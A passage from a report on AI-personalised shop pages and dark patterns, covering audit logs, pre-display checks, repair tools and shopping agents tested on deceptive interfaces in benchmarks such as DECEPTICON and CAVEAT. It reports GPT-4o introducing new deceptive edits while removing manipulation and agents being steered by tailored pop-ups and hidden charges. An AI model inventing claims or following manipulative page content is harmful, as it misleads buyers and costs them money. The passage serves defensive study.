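| Reason for each variation | "Trial first", with the rule or test that selected it and the versions it beat | Why Marta saw this page and Tom didn't |

The instruction matters because, as Chen and colleagues found, stating business goals makes dark patterns more common.

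The reason for a variation is the hardest entry to record accurately. A model can write a plausible explanation for a page whatever led to it, so the log should hold the rule, score or test result that the software used. If a single opaque model made the choice, an investigator could use the log to run the request again with one detail changed, for example by generating 200 pages with Marta's data and 200 more with the time changed to noon. If an offer that expires at midnight appears on 60 of the late pages and five of the noon ones, the software is responding to the hour. This works only if somebody has kept the version of the model that made the original choice.

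It also helps if investigators can find the same button on every version of a page, however it is worded. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave every interactive element on their test websites a permanent identifier so they could analyse clicks precisely. A shop could do the same for its buttons for refusing an offer or cancelling a subscription.

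Storing the pages costs little. A million 50-kilobyte pages take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, although images would add to this. Privacy is a stronger objection, since Marta's entry reveals that her back hurts. The trader can store her name separately, limit who has access, and delete the entry once the time for complaints and legal claims has passed. A baker can't build any of this, so the website builder would have to provide it.

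### Preventing false claims before display

The safest way to stop a model inventing a stock figure is to have ordinary software insert the figure from the product record. Prices, fees, discounts, delivery times and customer reviews can be handled the same way. For example, the model can write "Delivery in [delivery time]" and the software then fills the gap. The model could still add claims such as "selling fast" or "recommended by physiotherapists", so the shop also needs to restrict it to a list of approved claims about each product.

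Checking pages before they are displayed can catch some of the deceptive claims that other safeguards miss. One program can compare every number with the record, and a second model can look for claims that the page only implies. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pages contain a false claim, and the check stops 90% of those but also 5% of the accurate pages. Ten false pages would still reach customers, and the shop would block 495 accurate ones. Blocking that many accurate pages is tolerable if the affected visitors get a standard page that a person has read.

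The shop can also restrict what varies. Marta and Tom can see different headlines, pictures and reviews, while the price, the fees, the order form and the cancellation process stay the same for everyone. The shop probably loses little, because in the experiment on phone screens described earlier, people's tastes differed least over forms. The restriction also makes outside inspection practical again, because one visit shows the cancellation process that every customer faces. An inspector would still need some evidence that the shop keeps to the restriction.

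Finally, the shop can change what its software maximises. Suppose two versions of the trial page each get the same number of visitors. The version with the €40 charge in the last line brings 360 sales, 60 returns and 30 complaints. The version with the charge beside the button brings 330 sales, 30 returns and three complaints. Software that maximises sales picks the first. If it instead counts €100 for each mattress kept and subtracts €50 for each complaint, the first page scores €28,500 and the second €29,850, so it picks the clearer page.

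However, the shop has to wait until the 100-night trial ends before it has the figures. This approach also doesn't help with claims that buyers can't check, such as false stock notices, so the shop needs the first two measures for those.

### Software that removes dark patterns

Telling a model to avoid deceptive design had limited success in the tests described earlier. Another approach is to correct the page after the model generates it, either in the shop's system or in the visitor's browser.

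In *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) built 26 web designs, 22 of them containing dark patterns, and gave their code to GPT-4o with the instruction "Make that less manipulative". They fed each result back for further correction, ten rounds in all, and repeated the whole process five times. The results were best after the third round, when the model had fully removed the manipulation in 45% of cases and partly removed it in another 24%, but had broken the page in 16%.

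Some of the corrections were themselves deceptive. After removing text that shamed people for refusing, the model often greyed out one of the buttons. It also invented a promise that customers could cancel a subscription at any time and changed a product's size from XXL to XL. A shop that automatically published a page with such an error would be responsible for a new false claim.

The researchers then wrote a longer instruction with 12 rules to prevent these mistakes. Full removals rose to 72% and partial ones fell to 19%, while the model broke or falsified the page in 3% of cases. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers derived the rules from errors on the same 26 designs they used for the second test. One person rated the second set of results, whereas two had discussed the first.

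A newer system, DPAgent, finds and repairs dark patterns that affect privacy. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets (2026)* reports that it correctly identified 243 of 282 deceptive elements (86%) and repaired 218 of those, or 77% of the total. DPAgent and GPT-4o with the 12 rules were tested on different pages, so these results don't show which is better.

Repair software in the browser has two limits that a better model won't remove. It can darken a pale cancellation button, but it can't shorten a five-screen cancellation process that runs on the shop's servers. Schäfer and colleagues suggest warning the user about such patterns instead. The software also has no access to the shop's stock figures, so it has to either delete true low-stock notices along with the false ones or leave both.

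### Shopping agents as a defence

Tom could avoid the page by sending an AI agent to buy the mattress. An agent doesn't get tired at 11.40 p.m. and can read all the small print, but it won't necessarily resist manipulation better than Tom.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, gave agents 700 tasks, such as buying the cheapest bouquet, on pages that each contained an avoidable dark pattern. They generated 600 of the pages and copied 100 from real websites. On the generated pages, the dark patterns steered four agents with simple software between 71% and 79% of the time, and two more elaborate agents 60% and 68% of the time. On the copied pages, they steered the six agents between 55% and 71% of the time. The 200 people who tried the tasks fell for 31% of the generated patterns and 33% of the real ones. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed almost every generated task, so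 the pages weren't too difficult for them.

The test itself may have caused part of the gap between agents and people. While creating the 600 pages, the researchers tested each one on an agent and used the results to make the dark pattern harder to avoid. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) instead added dark patterns to 55 live websites and found that five agents and 29 people had similar weaknesses. Both groups avoided pre-ticked options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. Both usually resisted fake popularity messages, a tactic that steered the simple agents in *DECEPTICON* about 90% of the time.

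Cuvin and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to manipulate. Among four sizes of one model, the manipulation rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. However, the smallest completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so its lower rate may partly reflect failures that occurred before it reached the deceptive part of the page.

A shop that tailors its pages could also adapt its tricks to the agent's task. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested this on 45 shopping tasks. Some agents got only a warning that websites might be untrustworthy, while others got detailed rules, such as checking the basket and the total before paying. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did something unsafe after encountering the trick.

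| Trick | GPT-5.1, warning | GPT-5.1, rules | Claude Sonnet 4.5, warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pop-up | 0% | 0% | 62% | 41% |
| Pop-up written to suit the task | 2% | 0% | 100% | 89% |
| Unrequested item in the basket | 100% | 11% | 100% | 27% |
| Total 20% too high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Tailoring made the pop-up much more effective against Claude but hardly changed GPT-5.1's behaviour. The rules helped a lot with added items, but they also reduced the share of those tasks that GPT-5.1 completed from 53% to 9%. Neither model reliably detected an inflated total. An agent's provider could solve that with a few lines of ordinary code that add up the prices.

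The most recent test, *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), involved no false facts. It used nine imitation marketplaces where exactly one product best met each request. With neutral pages, agents from five model families bought that product 78.6% of the time. When the marketplace promoted other products through sponsored placements, fees disclosed late, scarcity messages and similar methods, the figure fell to 17.3%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that comparison, it fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Buying a less suitable product is a smaller harm than paying for an unwanted subscription, and the researchers didn't test people, who might have done no better.

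This study found that among newer models, the more capable ones resisted manipulation better, whereas *DECEPTICON* found that capability made agents easier to manipulate. On the general shopping tasks, with all the sales methods active and little reasoning, GPT-5 never bought the best product, GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.0%, and later models may do better still.

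But even GPT-5.6 Sol failed when the shop was large and the marketplace promoted other products. With 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, it found the best one in 90% of attempts on neutral pages, but in none of the 50 attempts with promotion. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product.

Li and colleagues greatly reduced this problem with two additions to the agent's software. One made the agent write down the buyer's requirements before browsing and keep them fixed. The other was a tool for checking, before payment, whether the search was complete and whether any facts were still missing. Together they raised the success rate in the large shop from 0% to 80%. Putting the same advice in the agent's instructions raised it only to 13.3%. In the general shopping tasks, the additions made purchases take about 2.6 times as long, which matters little to Tom if he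 isn't waiting at the screen.

With its users' permission, an agent's provider could also compare the pages that one shop shows to thousands of them and notice that only some see "only 2 left", which no single buyer can do. The provider would have less reason to look if the shop paid it commission, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would oblige the provider to disclose that conflict of interest.
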